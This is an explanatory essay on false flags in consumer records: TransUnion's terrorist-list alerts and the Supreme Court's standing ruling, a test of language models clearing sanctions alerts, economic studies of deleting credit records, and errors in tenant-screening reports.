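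On appeal to the Third Circuit, TransUnion raised defences that other list operators could easily use. It argued that an alert meant for sanctions compliance was not part of a consumer report. The court answered that little could be more central to someone's eligibility for credit than whether the law forbids lending to them. TransUnion also argued that the alert was not in Cortez's file because Accuity stored the data, but the Act's definition of a file covers information however a bureau stores it. Finally, TransUnion argued that an investigation would have been pointless because it could not change the Treasury's list, but Cortez had asked it to stop attaching someone else's entry to her, not to change the list.

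TransUnion also argued that the alert was accurate because "match" meant "possible match". The court disagreed, holding that the Act's standard of maximum possible accuracy "requires more than merely allowing for the possibility of accuracy". It added that a jury could reasonably expect the company to compare the two women's birth dates.

### Sergio Ramirez and the missing birth date

TransUnion changed little after losing. In October 2010, Treasury officials warned the company that a product without basic checks could "cause harm to innocent consumers". That November it reworded its alert to "potential match", according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in the next case, reprinted in TransUnion's *Appendix* (2020). It also began to require identical first and last names, which cut the false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. The lower rate is still poor because real matches are so rare.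 If one applicant in a million were really on the Treasury's list, a 0.5% rate would produce about 5,000 false alerts for each true one.

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California with his wife and father-in-law. The salesman ran a credit check and refused to sell Ramirez a car, saying he was on "a terrorist list". The credit report named two men on the list, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s, and gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976. Anyone who compared the birth years could have seen that he was neither man, but the salesman refused to check further and sold the car to Ramirez's wife.

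A dealer in this position has little reason to check an alert closely, because selling to a person on the list could bring a heavy penalty, while turning away an innocent customer loses only one sale. In this case, the dealer didn't lose the sale. TransUnion told its own customers in their contract not to refuse anyone solely because of an alert, but its reports gave no guidance on how to check one.

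When Ramirez called TransUnion, its staff repeatedly told him that there was no alert. The company then sent him a copy of his report that omitted the alert, and a day later a letter telling him that his name was a potential match. The letter did not explain how to dispute the match. Ramirez cancelled a family holiday abroad. On a lawyer's advice, he wrote to TransUnion, which removed the alert.

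Comparing birth dates would have prevented the false alerts on both Cortez and Ramirez, and probably most other false matches. If adults' birth years were spread evenly over 60 years and a checker allowed a difference of one year either way, an innocent person with a listed person's name would still match about 3 times in 60. The comparison would therefore remove about 95% of false alerts wherever the entry had a birth date. Some entries had no date, but that justified a fallback only for those entries.

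Magistrate Judge Corley (2017), in *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC*, noted trial evidence that Experian and DealerTrack had both checked Ramirez against the same list that month and correctly cleared him. TransUnion could not name any alert that had correctly identified someone on the list. By 2011 it was reviewing disputed alerts by hand, and it removed the alert in every case, so disputes worked for people who found out about their alerts.

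### From 8,185 people to 1,853

Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others who had received the same letter between January and July 2011. TransUnion sent the letter only to people who requested their own credit report, so the class excluded anyone with a false alert who had not requested one. The total number of people with false alerts was probably much higher.

The jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the Act in three ways: it matched consumers to the list carelessly, left the alert out of the reports it sent them, and did not enclose a summary of their rights with the letter. Consumers can recover fixed damages for a wilful breach without proving loss. After *Cortez*, TransUnion could hardly argue that it had misunderstood the law.

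| Stage | Who could recover | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jury, 2017 | All 8,185 | $984.22 fixed and $6,353.08 punitive damages each, about $60 million in all |
| Ninth Circuit, 2020 | All 8,185 | Punitive damages cut to $3,936.88 each, about $40 million in all |
| Supreme Court, 2021 | 1,853 for careless matching; only Ramirez for the other two claims | None set; case sent back |
| Settlement, 2022 | The 1,853, and others who could prove that an alert had gone out | $9 million fund |

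The main issue in the appeals was standing, the constitutional requirement that a person suing in federal court have a real injury that the court can remedy. Lenders had requested the reports of 1,853 class members during those seven months. TransUnion had the false alert on file for the other 6,332 but sent it to nobody. The Ninth Circuit thought the risk of disclosure was a sufficient injury, because the label was so damaging and credit reports are meant to be sent out.

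The Supreme Court reversed that decision by 5 votes to 4 in June 2021. The majority held that breaking a statute is not in itself an injury, even when Congress has given people a right to sue over it (Howe, *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*). Physical harm, financial loss and damage to reputation count, but a false statement damages a reputation only if somebody else receives it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, for the majority, compared the situation of the 6,332 to a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer. The Court also held that a risk that never comes true does not support damages (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2021). Nobody except Ramirez had shown that they had even opened the faulty mailings.

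Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by the three liberal justices, wrote in dissent that courts had long heard claims that a person's private rights were violated, including rights created by statute. He argued that TransUnion had violated duties it owed to each consumer personally. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, Thomas also considered it common sense that a letter identifying someone as a potential terrorist does harm. ABA Journal's *Thomas, liberal justices dissent in SCOTUS standing decision* reports that Justice Elena Kagan agreed that a concrete injury is necessary but would count a risk of harm as one.

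The drawer comparison seems weak for a credit bureau. People leave a letter in a drawer because they have decided not to send it, whereas TransUnion kept these alerts to sell them to the next lender that asked. The majority's point about proof is stronger. A dissenting judge in the Ninth Circuit had already complained that the class's lawyers offered no evidence about what happened to anyone but Ramirez. Testimony from a few other class members about how they felt on opening TransUnion's letter might have rescued some of the claims, though it would have been hard to do this for thousands of people.

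Bloomberg Law's *TransUnion Reaches $9 Million Deal in Terrorist Watch List Suit* (2022) compares the settlement with the $40 million that TransUnion had faced. The Northern District of California (2022) let members of the larger group claim too if they could show that their alert had reached a third party. Before lawyers' fees, $9 million split among the 1,853 alone comes to about $4,860 each, almost what the Ninth Circuit had allowed. The ruling therefore cost those people little, but it took nearly all the money from the other 77%, whom TransUnion had matched just as carelessly.

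### On a list that nobody has consulted

Someone who discovers a false flag on a US list before anyone uses it can still dispute the flag, if the Act covers the list, but has mostly lost the threat of a federal damages claim. The Supreme Court left room for people who face an imminent risk to seek a court order against it, but most courts have read the Act as giving private individuals no right to such an order. Regulators can still act. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, as Solove and Citron (2021) note in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, their critique of the ruling.

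List operators now have a weaker reason to fix errors early. Their potential liability depends on how many wrong flags they have sent out, and a person who complains in time to prevent harm has no damages to claim. In *Nelson v. Experian* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit ruled that the time and money a woman spent trying to correct her file were not a concrete injury on their own.

A flagged person may also lack standing to sue even when the flag was sent to a list user. In *Fernandez v. RentGrow* (2024), a tenant-screening company sent an apartment manager a report with a "possible OFAC match" for the wrong man. The trial court allowed a class action, reasoning that sending the report was the injury. The Fourth Circuit disagreed. *FCRA Class Action Review* (2025) explains that the applicant had to show that a third party read and understood the alert, whether or not it led to a refusal. According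 to JD Supra's *4th Circuit Holds Rental Applicant Lacks Standing to Bring FCRA Claims*, the manager testified that the application needed further review because of criminal record information, and could not remember looking at the OFAC entry.

The Fourth Circuit's rule makes the applicant's case depend on what a stranger remembers. It is also hard to apply to automated screening, because if a program processes the alert and no employee reads it, it is unclear who has understood it. An applicant whom the program rejects can point to the loss of a home, but one whom it only ranks lower or delays may have nothing to show a court.

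Class actions, the usual way to pursue many small claims, have also become harder to win because judges must separate members who were injured from those who were not. In *Labcorp v. Davis*, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a class may include uninjured people, but it dismissed the case in June 2025 without an answer. People also need to see the report to prove an injury. In one dispute, a mother sought the details of a criminal-record report so that she could challenge a housing provider's decision against her disabled son. The Second Circuit reversed a Fair Credit Reporting Act ruling in that case in February 2026 (Orrick, *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability, reverses FCRA ruling*, 2026).

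Whether TransUnion has improved is disputed. It asked Accuity for better software, which arrived in 2013. But in 2020, the law firm that had represented Cortez and Ramirez filed *Al-Shaikli v. Trans Union LLC*. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs alleged that TransUnion was still matching on first and last names and ignoring birth dates even when it had them.

### Can a language model clear the alerts?

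Banks that screen their own customers have the same problem on a larger scale. Their software searches for names, and nearly all the alerts it raises are false. Junior analysts clear them one at a time by comparing dates and spellings. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026), who works for a Turkish bank, tested whether open-weight language models could do this first review. A bank can run these models on its own computers without sending customer data abroad.

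The test used the British and EU sanctions lists and 12,200 invented customers. Of these, 1,200 were listed people whose names or birth dates Huyut had altered in realistic ways, for example by writing Abd al-Rahman in its Turkish form, Abdurrahman, or by swapping the day and month of birth. The other 11,000 were not on the lists, and included namesakes of listed people born at least five years before or after them, people with a similar surname and the same birth date as a listed person, and a general population.

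A conventional name search raised the alerts, and three models then judged each one under a written policy. They could clear an alert only if the person's birth date conflicted with every date on the list entry or the names were different. Small date errors and variant spellings did not count. All other alerts went to a senior investigator. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that cleared an alert only when the dates conflicted.

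| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared, of 1,097 | Innocent customers sent on for investigation, per 1,000 screened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send every alert on | 0 | 135.5 |
| Date rule | 0 | 24.4 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 21 | 16.9 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 24 | 7.0 |
| gemma-4-31b | 17 | 0.6 |

The date rule alone cleared 82% of the innocent customers and none of the listed people. The models cleared more innocent customers because they could distinguish a different surname from a respelled one, but they also wrongly cleared about 2% of the listed people. The date rule should allow for small errors, since a stricter version that treated any difference in dates as a conflict cleared about half of the listed people.

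The first results made the models look safer than the corrected ones did. Huyut had preregistered a test comparing how often each model and the date rule wrongly cleared people. A model passed only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference (roughly, the largest gap consistent with the data) was below 2 percentage points, and all three passed. Huyut then found that, because of a programming error, 21 of the listed customers had birth dates that conflicted with the list. The date rule had cleared most of them, correctly under the policy, but the test had counted these as wrong clearances. Without those customers, the upper end was between 2.5 and 3.2 points, so no model passed. The table excludes the 21 customers.

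The models made different kinds of errors. Deepseek mostly treated small slips in a date as conflicts, and Gemma often took respelled names for different ones. Qwen usually described the match correctly but wrongly cleared the alert anyway, which is a reason for anyone contesting a decision not to rely on a model's written explanation.

Turkish spellings caused more misses before any model saw an alert. The name search found all the listed people who used their exact names, but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. Adding a second search that compares names by learned similarity raised this to 74%. TransUnion's switch to matching only identical names reduced false alerts but would have missed any spelling not on the list. A looser name search followed by a date check does better on both false alerts and misses.

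Comparing birth dates would have cleared Cortez and Ramirez without a language model. It is harder to infer from Huyut's test how many other false alerts this check would have removed. The test's invented namesakes all had birth dates that the check was bound to reject, and most of the customers it failed to clear had been given a listed person's exact birth date, which is a rare coincidence in real life. A model would be most useful for entries with no birth date, where a match can be judged only by name.

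Huyut recommends leaving the date comparison to a fixed rule and having people review the alerts that the model clears, because a missed name puts the bank in breach of sanctions. From July 2027, EU law will require meaningful human involvement when banks use automated systems to refuse customers. Innocent customers, however, need people to review the alerts that the system keeps. Huyut's study ends when those alerts reach an investigator, so it does not measure how many innocent people would still lose an account or how long they would wait.

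## What happened when bad credit records were deleted

Sandra Cortez could fight TransUnion's terrorist alerts only because a car dealer acted on them in front of her. Retention limits also help people who never learn they were flagged, because flags are deleted on a set date even if no one complains. Rules that bar certain users from checking the list help them too. Legislators and credit bureaus have tried both. In several cases, an accident of timing or the size of a debt determined whose flags were deleted, so economists could compare similar people and work out the effects of deletion.

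None of these studies tested whether the deleted flags were accurate. Most were probably accurate, so the results show the effect of deleting mainly accurate warnings along with some errors.

### Who pays when a flag disappears

Without a flag to tell people apart, a lender has to treat everyone who otherwise looks the same alike. Economists call this pooling.

Suppose 1,000 similar people each ask a bank for a $1,000 loan. Of these, 800 have no flag, and 2% of them will fail to repay. The other 200 have a flag for an old default. For 150 of them the flag is correct, and 10% of those 150 will fail to repay. The remaining 50 flags are mistakes, and the people behind them are as reliable as anyone without a flag. All the bank can see is that 16 of the 200 flagged people default, or 8%. If defaulters repay nothing and the bank charges each group just enough to cover its losses, each borrower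 pays the following on top of the loan:

| Borrowers | Number | Flags stay | Only the false flags go | All flags go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No flag | 800 | $20 | $20 | $32 |
| False flag | 50 | $80 | $20 | $32 |
| Correct flag | 150 | $80 | $100 | $32 |

Deleting every flag saves the 200 flagged people $48 each and costs the other 800 people $12 each. Correcting only the errors costs the unflagged people nothing and is also the best outcome for the wrongly flagged, but it requires finding the errors first.

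So far, money has only moved from some people to others. But if 100 of the unflagged don't borrow because $32 is too much, the bank expects 30 defaults among the remaining 900 and has to charge about $33, which may put off a few more. This is adverse selection, in which a higher price drives away the safest customers, and it can reduce total lending.

Lenders also refuse people outright. If this bank turns away any group with an expected default rate above 3%, it lends to 800 people when it can see the flags and to nobody once they are deleted, because the pooled rate is 3.2%. With a limit of 4%, deleting the flags gets all 1,000 people a loan. The bank may also look for a substitute for the flag, such as income or postcode, which would hurt reliable people who are poor or live in areas with high default rates.

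### Chile's clean slate

In February 2012, Chile's Law 20,575 forced credit bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of anyone whose unpaid debts totaled less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) at the end of 2011. It covered about 2.8 million people, roughly a fifth of all adults. Press reports described it as relief for families that the 2010 earthquake had pushed into debt. The law applied only once, and bureaus continued to record new defaults.

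*The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2019) uses monthly records for every bank borrower in the country. People whose defaults were deleted under the law increased their borrowing by 46% relative to people who had never had one. Part of that gap should come from people who had never defaulted borrowing less, because lenders could no longer tell the two groups apart.

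To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a program to predict each borrower's chance of falling behind on a bank debt. Running it with and without the deleted records showed how much better or worse each person would look to a bank after the law. People whose predicted risk hardly changed, about a third of the sample, were the comparison group.

| | Looked riskier after the law | Looked safer after the law |
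| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 2.1 million | 608,000 |
| Change in new borrowing | −6.4% | +11.8% |
| Average per person over six months | about −$28 | about +$34 |

Across both groups, new borrowing fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million in six months. The median interest rate on small consumer loans rose from 26% to about 31%, while rates on large loans did not change. The people who lost most tended to be poor, had no default on file, and otherwise looked like defaulters to a bank. Seth Zimmerman, one of the economists, says in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help".

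The result assumes that the law did not affect the comparison group. Liberman and colleagues tested this by comparing people just above and just below the 2.5 million peso limit. In the comparison group, borrowing was the same on both sides of the limit, as expected if the law had no effect on them. Among people whom the law made look safer, those just below the limit borrowed considerably more. This supports the assumption well, but the data cover only banks and don't include interest rates for individual loans. Department stores lend to more Chileans than banks do, and they lost far more information, because banks could still see defaults at other banks through the regulator. National totals for store cards show no sudden change, but gains and losses could cancel out in those totals.

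A fall in borrowing isn't necessarily harmful, since some people are better off without a loan at 31% interest. The team therefore also estimated how much more the loans were worth to borrowers than they cost to provide. In its model, a low-risk group with a 2.9% default rate and a high-risk group with a 6.9% rate merge into one market with a 3.5% default rate. Adverse selection was already causing some loss of value before the law, and merging the groups increased that loss by 66%. The conclusion reverses if lenders were overcharging heavily. The break-even markups are about 50% over cost for safe borrowers and 100% for risky ones. The model also leaves out any benefit outside the credit market, such as getting a job.

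The team also simulated deleting other information. Hiding defaults at banks as well would have roughly doubled the loss in total lending. Hiding borrowers' sex would have left total lending almost unchanged, but nearly everyone whose predicted risk rose would have been a woman. Women in the data were lower-risk borrowers than otherwise similar men, and a lender that couldn't see their sex could no longer take that into account.

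### Swedish defaults and jobs

Sweden provides evidence on how deleting these records affects employment. Its credit registries delete a default after three years, but until October 2003 they did so only on 31 December of the third year. Better computers then let them delete each default exactly three years after recording it. As a result, someone who defaulted in February 2000 carried the flag for three years and eight months, while someone who defaulted in February 2001 carried it for only three years. Neither could have known about the change when they defaulted.

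Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, studied 15,232 pawnshop customers who had defaulted in 2000 or 2001 and then had no new default for 20 months. The change made little difference to people who defaulted late in the year, so comparing late defaulters from 2000 and 2001 could show how much the two years' groups would have differed without it.

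Losing the flag about five and a half months sooner raised the chance of working the whole year by 2.8 percentage points, from a base of 43%. Wages rose by about $480, equivalent to about $1,000 for a full year without the flag, or 7% of what these people earned. Access to credit rose by only about a quarter as much. The effect was larger for people whose flags were shortened by more months, as one would expect if the flag was the cause.

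The extra jobs could have come from extra credit, for example if a loan paid for a car repair that got someone to work. Bos and colleagues think employers' checks matter more. A Swedish bank sees how many defaults a person has, but an employer sees only whether there are any, so someone who missed one phone bill looks the same to an employer as someone who missed ten payments. Their best evidence is that when the flags were deleted, only people with many defaults got more credit, but people with few and many defaults gained about equally in employment. This evidence is suggestive, because the number of defaults wasn't random.

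A major limitation of the study is that it follows only people who had flags. If an employer with one vacancy now hired the formerly flagged applicant, someone else didn't get the job, and that person isn't in the data. The $1,000 therefore can't be read as a gain to Sweden as a whole, though even a pure reshuffle of jobs might be fair if the flag had been a bad reason to reject someone. The customers were also poorer and less educated than most Swedes, and the effect was strongest among those with the least schooling.

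### Bankruptcy flags in the United States

American bankruptcy records allow a similar comparison. People who file under Chapter 13 repay part of their debts over three to five years, while those who file under Chapter 7 give up some assets in exchange for cancelled debts. Credit bureaus remove the bankruptcy flag seven years after a Chapter 13 filing and ten years after a Chapter 7 filing, so at seven years only Chapter 13 filers lose it.

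Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, used this difference to study about 300,000 people in Equifax's files and 3.5 million in tax records. Credit scores rose by about 9 points when the flag was removed. Three years later, credit card limits were $1,328 higher, compared with an earlier average of $2,784, and card debt was $781 higher. The share of people with a mortgage rose by 2 percentage points in the first year, mostly among those whose flags were removed between 2008 and 2011, when lenders had become stricter.

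Employment didn't change. The tax data were large enough to rule out a rise of more than 0.4 percentage points, and the estimated effects were similarly small for minority workers and during the slump after 2008.

To find out why, Dobbie and colleagues looked at people whose flags had recently been removed and asked whether the old bankruptcy still predicted anything. It was still useful to lenders, because these people were 5 percentage points more likely than people with similar credit scores and no bankruptcy to fall behind on a credit card in the next three years, against a base of 19%. But they were about as likely as anyone else in similar work to be in the same job three years later. Staying in a job is a crude measure of doing it well, since good workers also leave, but if the flag doesn't predict even that, it is hard to see what an employer would gain from it.

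They attribute the contrast with Sweden to how common debt trouble is in each country. Surveys found that fewer than 1% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage, and a similar share on other loans, while about 21% of American households were late on some debt. The surveys didn't ask quite the same question, but that can't explain a thirtyfold gap. An employer will be more alarmed by a flag that applies to one household in a hundred than by one that applies to a fifth of applicants. The age of the flags may also matter, because Swedish flags were deleted after three years and American ones after seven. The American result is therefore weak evidence about recent defaults.

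It is less clear whether the extra credit helps people. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, studied the removal of flags after ten years and found that scores and card limits jumped, but that people later had lower scores and more missed payments than their full records would have predicted. Dobbie and colleagues found that the initial gain in scores shrank but saw no lasting damage within three years. They used a comparison group that still carried flags, whereas Musto compared people with their own earlier path, which becomes less reliable the further ahead it is projected. Dobbie and colleagues' result therefore seems more reliable for the first three years, though it can't rule out later harm.

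### When employers may not look

Some US states restricted employers' credit checks on job applicants instead of deleting flags from credit records. Washington was the first, in 2007, and about ten others followed, usually with exceptions for jobs such as those in finance. Campaigners argued that the checks punished people for illness or unemployment and fell hardest on Black and Hispanic applicants.

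*“No More Credit Score”*, by Ballance, Clifford and Shoag, found that after a ban on employer credit checks, employment rose by 3.7% to 7.5% among residents of the neighbourhoods with the lowest average credit scores, most clearly in government jobs. In neighbourhoods with slightly better scores, between about 630 and 650, employment fell relative to elsewhere. The paper also used 74 million online job advertisements to show that employers in low-score areas became more likely to demand a degree or previous experience. Unemployment among Black people of prime working age rose by 1 percentage point relative to white people.

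*Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2025) also found that bans on employer credit checks hurt Black job seekers. The bans cut their chance of finding a job by 3 percentage points and raised the rate at which Black new hires lost their jobs involuntarily by 4 points. Bartik and Nelson attribute this to other screening tools, such as interviews, being less reliable for Black applicants, with about 60% more random error than for white applicants. Credit reports can therefore help a group with poor average credit if employers' other ways of judging its members are even less accurate.

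A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose Black and white applicants have the same average ability, and a firm uses an interview and a credit report to hire everyone it estimates to be at least one standard deviation above average (roughly the top sixth). For white applicants, the random error in each is as large as the real spread in ability. For Black applicants, the credit report is equally accurate, but the interview has 60% more error. A careful firm gives noisy evidence less weight and estimates that applicants are closer to average, so few reach the hiring threshold.

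| | Interview and credit report | Interview only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White applicants hired | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Black applicants hired | 9.5% | 3.0% |

Without the report, the firm is less sure about every applicant, so everyone's chances of being hired fall. Black applicants lose two-thirds of their chances, while white applicants lose less than a third. The fall in total hiring is also consistent with data from real bans on employer credit checks. *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (2019) reports a 5.5% drop in job postings for affected occupations relative to exempt ones. The drop was larger in counties where many people had poor credit, and smaller in occupations where employers had other common ways to judge applicants.

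The two studies of Black workers disagree about why those workers lost out. Ballance and colleagues argue that employers replaced the credit report with degree and experience requirements, which would exclude people before they got an interview. Bartik and Nelson argue that firms still interviewed people but judged them less well. The rise in dismissals and layoffs supports Bartik and Nelson, since a firm that chooses badly will later let more people go, while a stricter degree requirement gives no obvious reason for that. If the areas with the lowest credit scores have many Black residents, job gains there are also hard to reconcile with a loss for Black workers overall, unless other people in those areas took most of the new jobs.

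Dobbie and colleagues, who reviewed earlier drafts, advise caution about all of this research. Most of the bans took effect around the 2008 recession, when labour markets were changing for many other reasons, and none of the studies could link job seekers' credit files to their employment records. When Dobbie and colleagues tested the bans on people known to have bankruptcy flags, they found no effect on employment. This weakens the claim that the bans helped people with the worst records, but it doesn't refute the studies of Black workers, because most job seekers have never been bankrupt.

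### Which flags can go cheaply

Whether deleting a record harms other people depends heavily on what the list's user is trying to predict. An old bankruptcy still helps a card issuer predict missed payments, but it doesn't seem to help an employer predict whether someone will stay in a job. Removing it from the version employers see should therefore do very little harm to other applicants. A ban on all credit checks is much broader, because it also hides clean records that could help applicants whom interviewers would underrate.

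Another good reason to delete a record is weak evidence of whose it is. In 2017 the American credit bureaus dropped civil judgments and many tax liens because they often couldn't tell whom the records belonged to. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* finds that a year later, people whose records were deleted were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits rose by 6%, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from groups in which the records had been common, because even this patchy information had helped lenders identify the reliable borrowers in those groups.

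Deleting credit records moves money from some borrowers to others, and it also creates waste, a loss that benefits no one. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2025), which applies its general result to the removal of bankruptcy flags, shows that when prices change only a little, the gains and losses of the two groups grow in proportion to the change, but the waste grows with its square. If a deletion raises the price for unflagged borrowers by 1% instead of 2%, they lose half as much, and the waste falls to a quarter. Deleting a weak flag is therefore mostly a decision about who should pay, which voters can reasonably settle in favour of people with old debts. Chile's law changed prices much more, with the price for the high-risk group falling by about half in the model.

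The Chilean and Swedish changes both surprised the people they helped, so neither study can show whether people would repay less if they knew in advance that a default would soon be deleted. Lenders' usual argument for long retention limits is that they would. Chile had also deleted defaults in 2002, so some borrowers may have hoped for another deletion. Within three years of the 2012 law, the number of people with a default on file had almost returned to its old level.

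## Tenant screening reports and eviction records

American credit bureaus began dropping civil judgments in 2017, including many from eviction cases, but landlords can still buy these records from tenant-screening companies. The companies combine them with criminal records and a credit report in a tenant screening report, which a landlord orders before choosing a tenant. *Which Information Matters* (So, 2022) cites an estimate of about 2,000 such companies in the United States.

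An eviction record begins when a landlord files a case in court. In most places the filing is public whatever the judge later decides, so a landlord can flag a tenant without proving anything. Landlords file about 3.6 million cases a year, according to *The “Scarlet E”* (Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues, 2025), and many do so to collect late rent, without meaning to evict anyone. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, about two filings in three led to an eviction order between 2000 and 2016, and the sheriff enforced about one in four. In Washington, DC, landlords carried out only 5.5% of the evictions they filed for in 2018.

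### How a company builds the report

Data brokers such as LexisNexis copy filings in bulk from county courts, often using software to collect them from the courts' websites, and sell them to screening companies. If a judge dismisses a case after the broker copies the filing, the broker's copy won't show the dismissal unless somebody updates it.

When a landlord enters an applicant's details, the screening company's software searches stored records for similar names and, where the records include them, birth dates. Most companies appear to do this without regular checks by staff, according to Upturn's *Response to the FTC’s Request for Information on Tenant Screening*, which cites the CFPB. Companies differ in what they do with the matches. Most of the 25 sample reports that So collected from 20 companies simply listed the records. One gave a dollar amount but didn't show whether the landlord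 had claimed it or a judge had ordered it.

Other companies turn the records into a score. SafeRent Solutions, for example, gives applicants a number from 200 to 800. The landlord chooses the cut-offs in advance, and SafeRent uses them to tell the landlord whether to approve the applicant, approve with conditions or decline.

Only 1.7% to 2.3% of renters have rent payments in their consumer reports, according to industry estimates cited by the CFPB. A tenant who paid on time for ten years and once had an eviction case dismissed may therefore have only that case on record.

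### Why a 30-day dispute comes too late

A screening company usually has 30 days to investigate a dispute. If a report wrongly shows an eviction, the landlord may reject the applicant and let the flat to someone else within days, before the company corrects the report. Applicants who keep looking in the meantime may pay a fee each time for a report with the same mistake.

An employer must send an applicant the report before rejecting them, but a landlord, like a lender, only has to send a notice afterwards. The CFPB found that many landlords don't consistently send this notice, so applicants don't know which company to complain to. Some renters told the agency that the same false information had reappeared in later reports. Correcting one company's file also doesn't correct the copies that other companies bought from the same broker.

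The National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials* reports similar complaints from its 2023 survey, which drew 253 responses from lawyers, advocates and counsellors. These respondents mostly meet tenants whose disputes have failed, so the survey can't show how often disputes succeed.

Extending the employer rule to tenants would help only if landlords also had to hold the flat during a dispute. An empty flat that rents for $1,500 a month costs its owner about $50 a day. Holding it for two days would cost about $100, a modest price for letting an applicant point out that the record belongs to somebody else, but holding it for a 30-day investigation would cost a month's rent. Disputes can therefore catch only the most obvious errors in time, and the screening company has to prevent the rest before it sends the report.

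### How often the records are wrong

*Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (Porton, Gromis and Desmond, 2021) examined more than 3.6 million court records from 12 states and found that, on average, 22% were ambiguous about how the case had ended or misrepresented the tenant's eviction history. An ambiguous record isn't necessarily false, and the study examined court data, not the reports that landlords buy. Screening companies could remove some of these errors, or add more by matching records to the wrong person. The 22% is therefore not the share of applicants whom landlords wrongly reject, but records with this many problems are a poor basis for automatic refusal.

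In 2022 the CFPB published two reports on the tenant screening industry, based partly on more than 24,000 complaints. Over 16,000 were about incorrect information, and about 4,500 were about the difficulty of getting errors fixed. The complaints can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many screening reports they came from. The CFPB's *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* uses public information from 17 companies and acknowledges that they may not represent the industry. Tenant screening has no equivalent of the FTC's 2013 study of errors in credit reports.

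Even an accurate record can mislead if landlords misread it. So recruited 209 American landlords through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked each to judge 25 invented applicants. The landlords could accept an applicant, accept with a larger deposit, or refuse. Some saw only that a record existed, some saw its details, and some saw a risk score with the details behind a link. The odds in So's results imply that landlords accepted these shares of the applicants with eviction records:

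| What the landlord saw | Case only filed, dismissed or settled | Judge ruled for the landlord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A record, no details | 74% | 73% |
| The details, no score | 74% | 68% |
| A risk score, with details behind a link | 65% | 42% |

Landlords accepted well over 90% of applicants with a clean report. They accepted 74% of applicants with an eviction case, whether or not the report said the case had been dismissed. Nearly half of the landlords who explained their decisions said they had a blanket policy on eviction records. One wrote that "it doesn't matter how long ago or how the case was disposed".

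The risk score had a much larger effect, which So describes as automation bias, a tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence. But the scores in this experiment were sensible, because So gave a "high" score only to tenants against whom a judge had ruled and a "mid" score to the others. Landlords who followed the scores were therefore drawing a distinction they had missed when they read the details themselves. The experiment didn't test whether they would follow a wrong score as readily. If they would, an error that feeds into a score is worse for the tenant than the same error in a list. The CFPB makes the related point that a single number can hide the faulty record behind it.

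In the experiment, 87% of the landlords managed ten units or fewer. According to research that So cites, large landlords rely more on software, so the results may understate how much scores matter in big apartment blocks.

### Three settlements over bad matching and stale records

The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018) against RealPage, a Texas company that sells software to landlords, sets out the rules the company used from 2012 to 2017 to match applicants to criminal records. The surname had to be identical, but a first name counted as a match if it sounded similar or began with the same three letters, so a search for Anthony Jones could return Antonio Jones or Antoinette Jones with the same birth date. If a court record gave only a year of birth, a matching year was enough, so Brianna Smith, born on 15 October 1967, would match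 a Brittany Smith born at any time in 1967.

The rule on partial dates was probably the more dangerous one. If adults' birthdays were spread evenly over 60 years, about 1 stranger in 22,000 would share an applicant's full birth date, and 1 in 60 would share the birth year. Suppose 300 people with criminal records in the applicant's state have the same surname and a similar first name. If their records give full dates, about 1 applicant in 73 will get a false match. If the records give only years, an applicant will get five false matches on average.

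RealPage removed some wrong matches, such as records from states where the applicant had never lived. But it had no procedure for catching contradictions within a report, and some reports included photographs of several different people. The complaint also says that applicants disputed such errors throughout the period, but RealPage did not change its practices.

RealPage paid $3 million, which the FTC called its largest civil penalty against a background screening company. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and said that the FTC had questioned a "minuscule fraction" of its results. It had also introduced new matching software in September 2017, before the settlement. It mainly argued that most courts don't release Social Security or driver's licence numbers, so every screening company has trouble with common surnames. This explains why RealPage couldn't be certain whose record it had found,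 but photographs can rule out a match without a Social Security number, and the company could have left doubtful records out, as the credit bureaus had done with civil judgments.

AppFolio, a California company, passed on its vendors' data without reasonable checks until at least April 2019, according to Willkie (2020), a law firm's summary of the case. Reports contained wrong names and birth dates, listed the same eviction more than once, and included evictions that were too old to report. AppFolio agreed to pay $4.25 million in December 2020, and the settlement barred it from reporting eviction records older than seven years (Consumer Finance Monitor, *FTC settles claims alleging tenant background screening company failed to use reasonable*, 2020). The FTC alleged that AppFolio, like RealPage, had received disputes and changed nothing.

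The renters got no money from the AppFolio settlement. *FTC Settlement Over Tenant Screening Algorithm Lacks Safeguards, Redress for Victims* (2020), from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reports that FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented partly for this reason. By October 2023 Chopra was running the CFPB, which joined the FTC in a case against TransUnion's rental screening unit. That case settled for $15 million, including $11 million for renters.

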